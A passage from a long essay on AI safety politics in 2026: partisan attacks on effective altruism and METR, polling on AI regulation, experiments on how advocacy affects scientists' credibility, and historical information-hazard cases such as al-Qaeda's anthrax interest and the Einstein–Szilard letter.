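The most open attempt to make AI safety partisan came in September 2026. After several prominent people in the AI industry called for slower development because of catastrophic risks, Trump replied that the fear of AI taking over was a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attacked what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy.

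*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains that officials wanted to stop the calls for regulation because they feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had driven up. Effective altruism was a convenient target because officials could discuss its members' politics instead of their warnings that AI was dangerous. In a 2024 survey, 70 per cent of members leaned left, and some have argued for open borders.

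The immediate trigger was warnings from industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, rather than a campaign by research organisations. An institute that refused to endorse any bill would still have employed people with ties to effective altruism, and could still have become a target.

METR is the best test of this because it measures what AI agents can do and does not campaign. It had just investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One leader of the investigation is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the companies they would be checking.

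*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) went further, placing METR in "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and comparing AI safety researchers with people who had tried to control disinformation on social media. Its case against METR included the chief executive's views on immigration, METR's work with RAND and its relationship with Anthropic. The article also objected to a proposal to require by law that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Such a law could give METR more influence whether or not METR asked for it. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a related charge about the funding of other groups.

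Concentrating on research clearly did not protect METR from attack, but it may have helped METR keep its access to politicians. On 30 September, nine days after the Foundation's article appeared, METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee at the invitation of its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) says that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have actually behaved. Hawley was already a critic of the technology industry, so his invitation is weak evidence of what other Republicans thought. To judge how much METR's restraint helped, we would need to compare it with a similar evaluator that had campaigned for a bill, and there is no obvious candidate.

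### What voters think

Politicians have divided over AI much more than voters have. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two thirds of Americans, including 61 per cent of Republicans, wanted more regulation in October, after the attacks on effective altruism. Overall support had been 60 per cent in December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters have found similar results. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters during the attacks, found that 73 per cent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* found identical support in both parties for compulsory safety tests before a model's release, which is close to what the senator's bill would require.

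The gap between the parties is wider on the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. The gap is wider still when a question mentions party leaders. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, the parties differed by 65 percentage points, which was the smallest gap on any issue in the survey.

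| What respondents said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | Tech.co | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% | 65 |

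These polls asked different people different questions, so the table cannot measure the effect of a cue precisely. But the pattern fits the theory, since voters agree most about a specific safeguard that neither party has claimed and least when they have to choose between two politicians.

Many Republicans seem not to have adopted Trump's position on AI, or not to know what it is. In *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 42 per cent were unsure. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In a September poll reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), 42 per cent of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40 per cent trusted Democrats more. Labow's poll let people say they trusted neither party, and 39 per cent did.

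There are some early signs that voters are dividing over AI by party. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that Democrats and Republicans saw about the same risk of losing jobs to AI until the end of 2025, but differed by 4.2 points early in 2026. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic's scores differed by only one point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards from its models. An attack by a party's leaders does not always change its voters' views, at least within a few months.

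China may be the issue most likely to divide the parties. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans favoured keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but that the parties differed more over competition with other countries. In a Politico poll that September, Americans were split over slowing AI development if doing so might benefit China.

Other surveys found clearer majorities for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a majority for stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since "careful" development sounds sensible to almost everyone, while a slowdown has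 an obvious downside. An organisation that recommends outside tests can expect broader support than one that recommends a pause, and should not assume that a poll about regulation measures support for both.

### Money for both parties

Some people in AI safety tried to prevent a partisan split by supporting candidates from both parties. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network included one election group for Democrats and another for Republicans. Both groups backed candidates who favoured binding rules for advanced AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main results.

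- Four Democrats whom the network supported won, including Scott Wiener, who had written California's two AI safety bills.
- Four of the five Republicans whom it supported lost. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the exception.
- Leading the Future, a rival network funded mainly by technology investors and OpenAI's president, lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered.

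Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so most of these candidates might have won or lost without any help. The results are poor evidence that voters rewarded Democrats for supporting AI safety or punished Republicans for it. The same caution applies to two more combative groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance. All 11 of their targets lost, but Senator Jon Husted was counted twice, and only one target was a Democrat.

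The elections may still affect how partisan the subject becomes. Giving money to both parties shows that a donor is willing to work with either, but the donor cannot control who wins. The network sought support in both parties and ended up with more allies among Democrats. If those Democrats now introduce AI safety bills together, Republicans will see a list of Democratic sponsors, whatever the donors intended.

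Most research organisations have no part in these decisions, but they often share funders, former colleagues or subject matter with people who do. A Republican who has just survived an attack advertisement about AI may refuse to meet an evaluator without checking which organisation paid for the advertisement.

### Lovely's argument that partisanship does little harm

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that advocates worry too much about making an issue partisan. He thinks that when a politician takes up a popular issue, the politician looks better and the issue looks no worse. Trump backed down over tariffs and the immigration crackdown in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed a company's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said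 they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

Lovely also thinks a pause in AI development probably depends on Trump, who will resist anything he expects to hurt the stock market. Only strong public pressure could change his mind, and many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan. Lovely therefore wants funders to support groups on both the left and the right, and doubts that many groups would refuse money from a donor who also funds the other side.

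The polls support part of this. Public support for regulation was higher after the September attacks than in the previous December, and most Republicans still wanted more regulation. Officials can evidently adopt an idea from a movement they have attacked. Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian" only weeks before the Super Intelligence Force asked him in October to set up incident reporting.

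But Lovely's examples are cases where pressure seemed to work. Zapler (2026), in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, lists tariffs, the Iran war and AI among the positions that Trump still held against public opinion in September 2026. When Trump paused many of his tariffs in April 2025, he was also reacting to falling markets. Lovely accepts that on AI the markets would push him the other way.

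Popularity also does not guarantee votes in Congress. In 2013 more than eight in ten Americans, including most Republicans, wanted background checks on people who buy guns at shows or online. President Obama campaigned for them after the Sandy Hook school shooting. A bill with a main sponsor from each party got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed, and only four Republicans supported it. Legislators worry about the voters who will punish them, and those voters may be a small minority with strong views. Popular AI regulation could fail in the same way if its opponents care more about it than its supporters do.

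Whether Lovely's advice makes sense depends on whom an organisation has to persuade. Suppose a partisan reputation makes a messenger 28 per cent less persuasive to the other party, as in the experiment with ChatGPT. The messenger would need to reach about 1.39 times as many of that party's voters (1 ÷ 0.72) to have the same effect. A popular broadcaster could do that easily. An evaluator trying to persuade the three undecided members of a committee has no one else to reach, so it would lose some of its influence. Partisan allies can therefore be a good choice for a mass campaign but a bad one for an institute whose work depends on a few legislators.

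Some of those allies can come from the right. The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that found wide support for regulating AI, and the institute has also warned publicly against overriding state AI laws. A Republican legislator is more likely to see that warning as coming from their own side than if it came from an organisation with roots in effective altruism.

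### How much research organisations contribute

The clearest case against research organisations is RAND's involvement in Biden's AI order, but it is hard to show that RAND changed the outcome. Trump revoked the order together with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda, on subjects from immigration to the climate, and would almost certainly have revoked it even if no outside expert had contributed. RAND's involvement may have mattered more afterwards, because critics could point to a documented link between a funder, a research organisation and a Democratic president.

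Researchers could have reduced that risk by waiting for support from both parties, as Green-Lowe advised. Those who thought time was short didn't wait, and they got reporting rules sooner, but the rules lasted less than 15 months.

Research organisations are less responsible for the September attacks. Officials were responding to warnings from the industry and wanted to protect economic and military aims they would have had anyway. But much of the material for the attacks came from the field's shared funders, its close personal ties and its members' politics. An organisation can reduce some of these links by hiring more widely and finding other sources of money, but not by declining to endorse a bill.

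One institute's endorsement of a state bill is very unlikely to divide voters, most of whom will never hear of it. It might influence a few legislators who notice the bill's other supporters. In Massachusetts, Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers, so an AI testing bill can pass without Republican votes, and its supporters have little reason to seek them. The institute could give them a reason by asking for a Republican co-sponsor before it agrees to endorse the bill.

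## Whether advocacy costs researchers their credibility

Endorsing the bill could also make people less willing to believe the institute's test results. Hyde's case for keeping science out of politics depends on this risk, which many researchers assume is real. Several teams have tested it by showing people a scientist or journal that takes a public position, then asking how much they trust that source. Scientists could often recommend a policy without losing any trust, but they lost a lot when they sided with a party or candidate, mainly among people on the other side.

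### Recommending a policy

In summer 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. In one of the most neutral versions, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had recently passed 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or backed a particular measure, such as limits on emissions from coal power plants.

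Wilson's credibility fell noticeably only when he called for more nuclear power plants, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written by one of the researchers. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes even that fall as slight. Wilson's advocacy did not noticeably reduce trust in scientists in general. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, even when he recommended nothing.

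This was a gentle test, because participants saw a post about an interview, not the interview itself, and rated every version as more scientific than political. Wilson also spoke only for himself, and people might react differently to an institution. Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to speak out without considering the consequences.

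Kotcher also worked on the experiment by Beall and colleagues, who varied both the topic and the proposal. In late 2015, 2,453 Americans read an extract from a newspaper article by Wilson, who was now an expert on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only a warning. Others also read a proposal for a law, either mild or more controversial. The table shows how much each proposal changed Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with the warning alone. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

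| Topic | Mild proposal | Change | Controversial proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38* |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal building | +0.26* |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29* | A compulsory measure | +0.01 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medical marijuana | +0.17 |

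Wilson lost credibility only when he advocated compulsory flu shots, and he gained credibility from three other proposals. Controversy alone does not explain this, because participants rated the compulsory climate measure almost as controversial as the flu shots (3.51 versus 3.64 out of 5), and it did not hurt his credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest that people object more to measures that affect them personally. Everyone would have needed the flu shot, while the climate measure would have affected people who own land on the coast, and few do.

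Whenever Wilson proposed a law, people noticed that he was trying to persuade them, but they did not hold it against him. On flu and climate change, those who thought he wanted to persuade the public found him slightly more credible, but those who thought he was promoting himself found him less credible on every topic. These are only correlations, and people who already trusted Wilson may have assumed he had good motives.

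A law requiring outside tests of AI models would apply to a handful of companies. In that respect it is more like limits on coastal building than compulsory flu shots. Polls have also found that voters in both parties support it. The institute could therefore probably recommend such tests without losing much public trust. But as a tester, it would stand to gain from the law, and Wilson had no such interest in flu shots or solar panels. If people thought the institute wanted the work, they might react as they did when they thought Wilson was promoting himself.

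### Admitting to values

An organisation that recommends a policy could try to earn trust by explaining the values behind it. Lindblom's thoughtful partisan does this, and many philosophers of science recommend it. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in two online experiments with 494 and 482 Americans. Participants read a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that some scientists suspect of harming health. In the first experiment, Spence concluded either that BPA was harmful or that it was not. In the second, he recommended either more regulation or less. Some versions of the slide added that Spence put public health before economic growth, or the reverse.

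Disclosing values never raised trust, even among people who shared them. When Spence said he put growth first, trust fell by about one point on a seven-point scale in both experiments. When he said he put health first, trust fell by 0.46 points if he was assessing the science, but did not clearly change if he was recommending a policy.

The contrast was sharpest among people who put health first. If Spence said he shared that priority and then concluded that BPA was harmful, their trust in him fell by 0.92 points. If he said the same and then recommended more regulation, it barely fell. These people apparently expected values to influence a recommendation but suspected that values had distorted a finding. An institute could respond by publishing its test results separately from its policy recommendations and explaining its values only in the recommendations.

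These results are a poor argument for hiding values. Participants who read nothing about Spence's values had no reason to think he was concealing any, whereas a real organisation has critics who look for them. METR's opponents publicised its staff's political views and personal ties, which METR had not mentioned. Disclosure by an opponent could well do more damage than a scientist's own open statement, but Elliott and colleagues did not test how people react to it.

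The conclusion affected trust more than disclosure did. Spence scored 1.33 points higher when he found BPA harmful than when he found it safe, and 1.46 points higher when he called for stronger regulation than when he called for weaker regulation. But the participants came from a website that pays people for small tasks, and they were younger and more liberal than Americans as a whole, so other audiences may respond less favourably to a call for regulation.

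### Siding with a candidate or a party

*Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020 damaged the journal's credibility far more among Donald Trump's supporters than among Biden's. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) surveyed 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the others read about the journal's new visual design. All of them then said how well informed and unbiased they thought *Nature* was.

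Reading about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden lowered Trump supporters' rating of how well informed the journal was by 0.85 standard deviations, and their rating of its impartiality by 0.63. The effect was two to three times as large among those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. Biden supporters thought *Nature* slightly better informed after reading about it, but did not think it any less biased.

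Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. Zhang offered all participants free articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, which were spreading fast at the time. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the new design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Yet the endorsement did not measurably change anyone's view of which candidate would handle the pandemic or use science better.

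*Nature*'s endorsement may also have reduced trust in other scientists. Trump supporters who read about it trusted American scientists in general less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence for this wider effect. If the wider effect is real, it supports Bergal and Hyde's worry that some of the harm from advocacy falls on people other than the advocate.

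Scientists can lose trust by revealing their politics, even if they don't endorse anyone. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented academics, each with a short Twitter biography and a real post that suggested their politics. Respondents rated the neutral academic the most credible. The table shows how the others compared.

| Academic's apparent politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
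|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same as neutral | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same as neutral | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

For a research organisation, the difference between the parties matters more than the averages in the first column. An academic who seems strongly Democratic loses 26 per cent among Republicans, but only 11 per cent overall because Democrats don't mind. The same team repeated the experiment with 2,000 more people and got almost the same results. Participants knew little about each academic beyond their politics, job and university, so a long record of good work might soften the effect.

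Alabrese and colleagues also tested the effects of political research and political identity separately. Participants saw an economist who posted either about abstract economic theory or about new research showing that certain policies harmed migrants' health. Republicans rated the economist who posted the migration research 12 per cent less credible, even though the profile didn't indicate a political side. Adding "advocate for equality" to the biography lowered that rating by another 5 per cent, while adding "proud patriot" instead raised it by about 5 per cent. Democrats rated the economist who posted the migration research 8.6 per cent more credible.

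Republicans therefore reacted more strongly to the finding than to the label. This weakens the case for avoiding advocacy, because an institute that only publishes can still lose the trust of people who dislike its results. If it reports that the latest AI models can help someone make a weapon, opponents of regulation may trust it less whether or not it endorses a bill. If it then endorsed one, it could lose only the trust these people still had in it.

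### Presenting a policy as one option

Tone matters as well as content. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) reports three experiments in Germany, each with about 2,000 people. Participants read a news story in which a scientist reported a finding and gave advice about closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights or shooting wolves near homes. In one version, the scientist treated the finding as proof that a policy was right. In the other, the scientist presented it as a good argument for the policy but said society should weigh it against other concerns. The paper calls the first scientist an "epistocrat" and the second an "honest broker".

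In the schools experiment, for example, a child psychiatrist had found that young people were suffering badly from the restrictions. In the epistocrat version, he said that closures were no longer justifiable and that politicians must listen to the science. In the honest broker version, he saw good reasons to keep schools open but added that people were still catching the virus, and called for an open discussion of how to balance the two.

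People trusted the honest broker about 0.4 points more on a seven-point scale when the topic was flights or wolves. Nearly all of the gain came from people who disagreed with the advice. Trust in the scientist rose by 0.51 to 0.76 standard deviations among those far on the other side of the debate, while people who agreed with him trusted him about equally in both versions. The effects were small or absent when the topic was schools, and people who wanted schools open trusted the psychiatrist slightly less when he was modest about his advice. Post and Bienzeisler suggest that a year of heavy news coverage had already fixed many people's opinions on schools.

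Both versions of the scientist recommended a policy, whereas Pielke's honest broker would set out several without favouring one. The experiment had no version in which the scientist gave no advice, so it is better evidence about how to advocate than about whether to. Post and Bienzeisler also did not measure whether participants changed their minds about the policy, and the epistocrat may have been more persuasive, at least among people who were undecided.

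Even so, the institute would lose almost nothing by adopting the modest style. It could tell legislators that developers' own tests had missed dangerous abilities, that this was a good reason to require outside tests, and that legislators would have to weigh the benefit against the expense and delay. This would still be a clear recommendation, and opponents would have less reason to think that the institute was using its expertise to end the argument.

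A scientist can be modest about a policy without sounding detached. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) showed 882 Americans blog posts in which a climate scientist either kept to the facts or expressed hope or fear and told a story about his family in a heatwave. Neither emotion nor personal stories significantly reduced his credibility.

### How the results fit together

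Recommending a policy usually does little harm to a scientist's credibility. Backing a contested measure can damage it, depending on the measure, and siding with a party or candidate damages it badly among that party's or candidate's opponents. Germans' stated preferences follow a similar pattern. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 81 per cent of those surveyed in April 2020 agreed that political decisions about the pandemic should be based on science, but that they were more divided about whether scientists should get involved in politics.

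The average loss of credibility can be misleading. Advocating compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by about 0.27 standard deviations. *Nature*'s endorsement lowered its reputation for being well informed by about the same amount across all the Biden and Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment, because gains among Biden supporters offset part of the loss among Trump supporters. But *Nature*'s loss came entirely from Trump supporters, while Beall and colleagues found that political ideology did not account for the pattern in their results. A research organisation that needs votes from both parties has more reason to worry about a loss like *Nature*'s, even when the averages match.

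It is less clear whether scientists protect their credibility by keeping to their own field. Kotcher's result fits the idea, since a climate scientist has no special knowledge of nuclear power plants. The flu experiment does not, because Wilson was a public health expert recommending a vaccine. Alabrese and colleagues found no sign that their academics lost less credibility when they posted about their own discipline, though the experiment was not designed to test this. Staying within one's expertise is still sensible because it makes mistakes less likely, but it may not protect a scientist's credibility with the public.

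The experiments also did not test the endorsement of a bill, which is the case the institute most needs to understand. An endorsement is more specific than most of Wilson's proposals, and it links the institute to the bill's sponsors. People may see the endorsement as a policy recommendation if the sponsors come from both parties, but Republicans may treat it more like the endorsement of a candidate if the sponsors are all Democrats.

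### What researchers fear

Scientists tend to expect more damage to their credibility than the experiments have found. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 scientists from various countries how much the public trusted scientists who kept their politics off social media, and asked them to guess the figure for those who posted about politics. On average they predicted a 30 per cent loss of trust, but the measured loss was 16.6 per cent.

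Many scientists worry more about losing credibility with their colleagues than with the public. *Advocacy* (Messling, Lu and van Eck, 2025) reports on 2018 interviews with 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists feared that others in the field would suspect them of bending their results to suit a cause, or of using their authority on subjects they did not know well. Other scientists judge whether research is sound, so losing their respect can end a career. Younger interviewees often wanted to speak out but planned to wait until they had established a reputation. One had heard a senior researcher publicly accuse a group of colleagues of only wanting fame.

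Some interviewees thought saying nothing was also risky. One who had stayed out of the argument said, "I've been accused of being an advocate on the other side." Others felt a duty to speak up when politicians misused their findings, or to warn people, much as a doctor has a duty to tell a patient about cancer.

Messling and colleagues also describe how a scientist can become an advocate without meaning to. The scientist presents results to officials and takes care not to recommend a policy. When policy does not change, the scientist assumes the officials misunderstood and explains the results again. But the officials may have understood and decided that something else mattered more. By the third briefing the scientist is pressing for a policy, even if the slides still recommend nothing. An institute that only gives briefings could easily fall into this, and should ask officials what they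 made of the evidence before offering to explain it again.

These interviews took place while scientists were marching in protest at the treatment of science under Trump, and the interviewees were describing their fears, so the interviews cannot show how often colleagues actually punish advocates. The fears can still make it harder for an organisation that advocates to hire, because some good researchers will turn down its jobs if they believe that working there will harm their careers.

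### Officials and journalists

Nearly all of these experiments asked members of the public to judge a single scientist. A research organisation depends more on officials, legislators' staff and journalists, who know more about politics and have more time to check its record.

Doberstein, a professor at the University of British Columbia, ran an experiment with analysts in the provincial government, described in UBC Okanagan's *Do think tanks matter* (2016). The analysts found a report more credible when it seemed to come from academics than from a think tank or a research-based advocacy group. Doberstein said some people might welcome this scepticism about groups whose conclusions tend to match their own ideology, but he worried that many analysts were taking shortcuts and giving academics "a free pass". In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter*, he concluded that many policy professionals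 seem to think most think-tank research lacks credibility. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) describes a study that repeated and extended the experiment.

A university centre has more credibility to lose from advocacy than a think tank, because officials already doubt think tanks. But Doberstein compared different kinds of organisation, not the same organisation before and after it endorsed a bill. An analyst who has worked with an institute for years may care more about whether its past figures were right than about what kind of organisation it is.

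In one field experiment, policymakers were also more likely to adopt a recommended policy after hearing about it from a source that shared their ideology, but not from one with the opposite ideology. Think tanks and leading newspapers were equally effective when their views matched the policymaker's. A political reputation might therefore help an organisation that needs only one party's votes, but not an evaluator that has to persuade both.

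Journalists reacted much as the public did. Alabrese and colleagues showed 135 journalists shorter profiles of academics, and they rated a strong Republican 33 per cent less credible than a neutral academic. They rated a strong Democrat only 5 per cent lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But 62 per cent of these journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones rated the Democrat 18 to 28 per cent lower. More than half thought that featuring a politically active scientist could affect their newspaper's credibility, though many were still willing to contact one. Reporters may therefore still call an organisation with a political reputation, but some may introduce it as a partisan source.

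### Credibility that nobody uses

An advocate could reply that credibility has no value for policy until someone uses it. If an institute protects its reputation for twenty years and no law is any better as a result, it might as well have risked that reputation by advocating for a policy.

This is a good reply to an organisation whose reports nobody reads, but it is weaker against one whose results already affect decisions, because other people regularly rely on that organisation's credibility. When a senator cites the institute's tests and the bill's opponents accept the numbers, the institute has influenced the debate without taking a side. If it endorses the bill, it gives up some of that influence for a better chance that the bill will pass.

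Whether an endorsement is worth the lost credibility depends partly on how many decisions are still to come. Suppose it would reduce the institute's influence on every later decision by a tenth. If the institute expects to inform ten more decisions, all as important as this one, it loses the equivalent of its entire influence on one of them; if it expects only two more, it loses a fifth of that. The case for endorsing is therefore strongest when the present decision matters much more than later ones, as it might if powerful AI arrives within a few years. But an organisation that treats every year's bill as the decisive one will lose influence each time.

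The damage to credibility also depends on how long people remember. Zhang measured trust only minutes after participants had read about the endorsement, and noted in Springer Nature Communities' *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* that the effect might be short-lived or lasting. If most people forget within months, the institute could endorse the Massachusetts bill in December and regain their trust by the time its next results come out. Legislators who voted against the bill will probably remember for longer, as will the companies that would have to pay for the tests.

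## How drawing attention to a danger can increase it

An institute that keeps its credibility faces another risk, that people will believe its warning and respond dangerously. Suppose the institute supports the senator's bill by telling a public hearing that the newest AI models could help an amateur attack a water system. Some legislators may then vote for outside testing. But an extortionist may also get the idea of attacking a water system from the hearing, and a foreign government may conclude that it needs such a model.

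### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can cause harm. He first sorted them by what one person conveys to another. Three of his types matter most here.

| Type | Source of the risk | Bostrom's example | Possible example at the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen | The exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards |
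| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb | A kind of misuse that nobody outside the institute has thought of |
| Attention hazard | Emphasis on something already known | Public debate that concentrates on defence against viruses | A press conference about a weakness that is already in the literature |

Drawing attention to a danger can do harm because an attacker has to work out which of the many ways to hurt people would succeed, and a warning shortens that search. Bostrom points out that the better defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Repeating a fact can therefore do harm even if anyone could have looked it up.

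Advocacy is especially prone to this hazard. A researcher might describe a danger once, in a journal that a few hundred specialists read, while an advocate repeatedly tells people with money and power that it matters more than their other concerns. Segerie wants policymakers to hear the same message from several independent people. This is probably good advice for persuading them, but everyone else who hears the message also learns that the subject is important. Advocates also like vivid examples, and Bostrom lists vividness as a separate hazard because a striking description can affect people in ways that dry prose does not.

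Removing the details from a report deals with a data hazard but may leave the attention hazard in place, because the report's purpose is to emphasise the danger. Bostrom did not try to estimate how often any of these harms occur, and he liked to believe that studying a risk usually reduces it. Historical cases give some idea of when studying a risk fails to reduce it.

### Al-Qaeda and the bag of sugar

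In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief about a book on biological weapons. He said that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention ..." by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy they were to make. An American journalist later found the message on a computer bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of it.

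Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. But al-Zawahiri did not name him, and George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

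Harmouch (2026) traces al-Qaeda's work on weapons of mass destruction to a longstanding ambition, which bin Laden described as a religious duty. Western warnings therefore probably did not create the group's wish to kill large numbers of people, but they may have helped it choose a weapon, which is the kind of help Bostrom describes.

The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of a few thousand dollars and never produced a usable weapon. The first scientist al-Qaeda recruited could not get what he needed, and the group abandoned its laboratory when American-led forces attacked Afghanistan in 2001. As the Combating Terrorism Center explains, even governments with large scientific teams have struggled with such weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax despite having plenty of money. So the officials who talked about how easy these weapons would be to make were misleading the public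 as well as encouraging al-Zawahiri. Stressing how often such programmes fail would have been more accurate and given him less reason to start one.

The warnings also did some good. A month after Cohen's broadcast, the Pentagon announced it would vaccinate all American troops against anthrax. Nobody can say whether that benefit outweighed the encouragement to al-Qaeda, but Cohen could have argued for vaccination without holding up a bag of sugar on air.

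### The letter to Roosevelt

Cohen did not mean to persuade al-Zawahiri, but a warning can also increase a danger by persuading the person it was meant for, as the history of the atomic bomb suggests.

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. He feared that this would make a bomb possible and wanted physicists to keep their results secret. Few were willing. Physics Today (1976) explains that even scientists who felt responsible for the consequences of their discoveries found secrecy abhorrent. That April a French team published an important paper on fission. A committee to coordinate German fission research met a week later, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. At about the same time, the Hamburg physicist Paul Harteck told the military authorities in Berlin that the first country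 to use nuclear explosives would have an advantage nobody could match.

In August Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. They warned that a bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. They also asked the government to stay in touch with physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help speed up experiments. The basic physics was already in the journals, so the letter mainly gave Roosevelt a reason to pay attention. When Szilard later published an article addressed to Stalin, the editors wrote in a note that this approach to Roosevelt had mobilised the effort that produced the bomb.

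Einstein's letter to Roosevelt gets too much credit for the American bomb project. The American government spent little on the subject in the two years after the letter. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that Roosevelt approved the project in October 1941, after British physicists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Holloway also stresses that scientists in several countries were already pursuing the same research. The United States would probably have started a bomb project during the war without Einstein's letter, though perhaps later.

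Even so, the outcome was very different from what Szilard and Einstein wanted. Germany in effect decided not to build a bomb, for reasons historians still dispute. America built one, and its use on Hiroshima led Stalin to turn a small research project into a crash programme. In May 1945 the heads of the Soviet project were asking for about 400 more people. By 1951 more than 600,000 people, including miners and builders, were working on it in some way.

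Einstein later said that signing the letter had been a great mistake, but that the danger of a German bomb gave him some justification. It is hard to blame him, given what he knew in 1939. German scientists were interested in a bomb, and a world in which only Hitler had one would have been far worse. A warning can be accurate and reasonable and still start something that the people who gave it cannot control. Szilard found this out in 1945, when he tried and failed to stop the government from using the bomb on Japanese cities.

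### What Flyorov noticed

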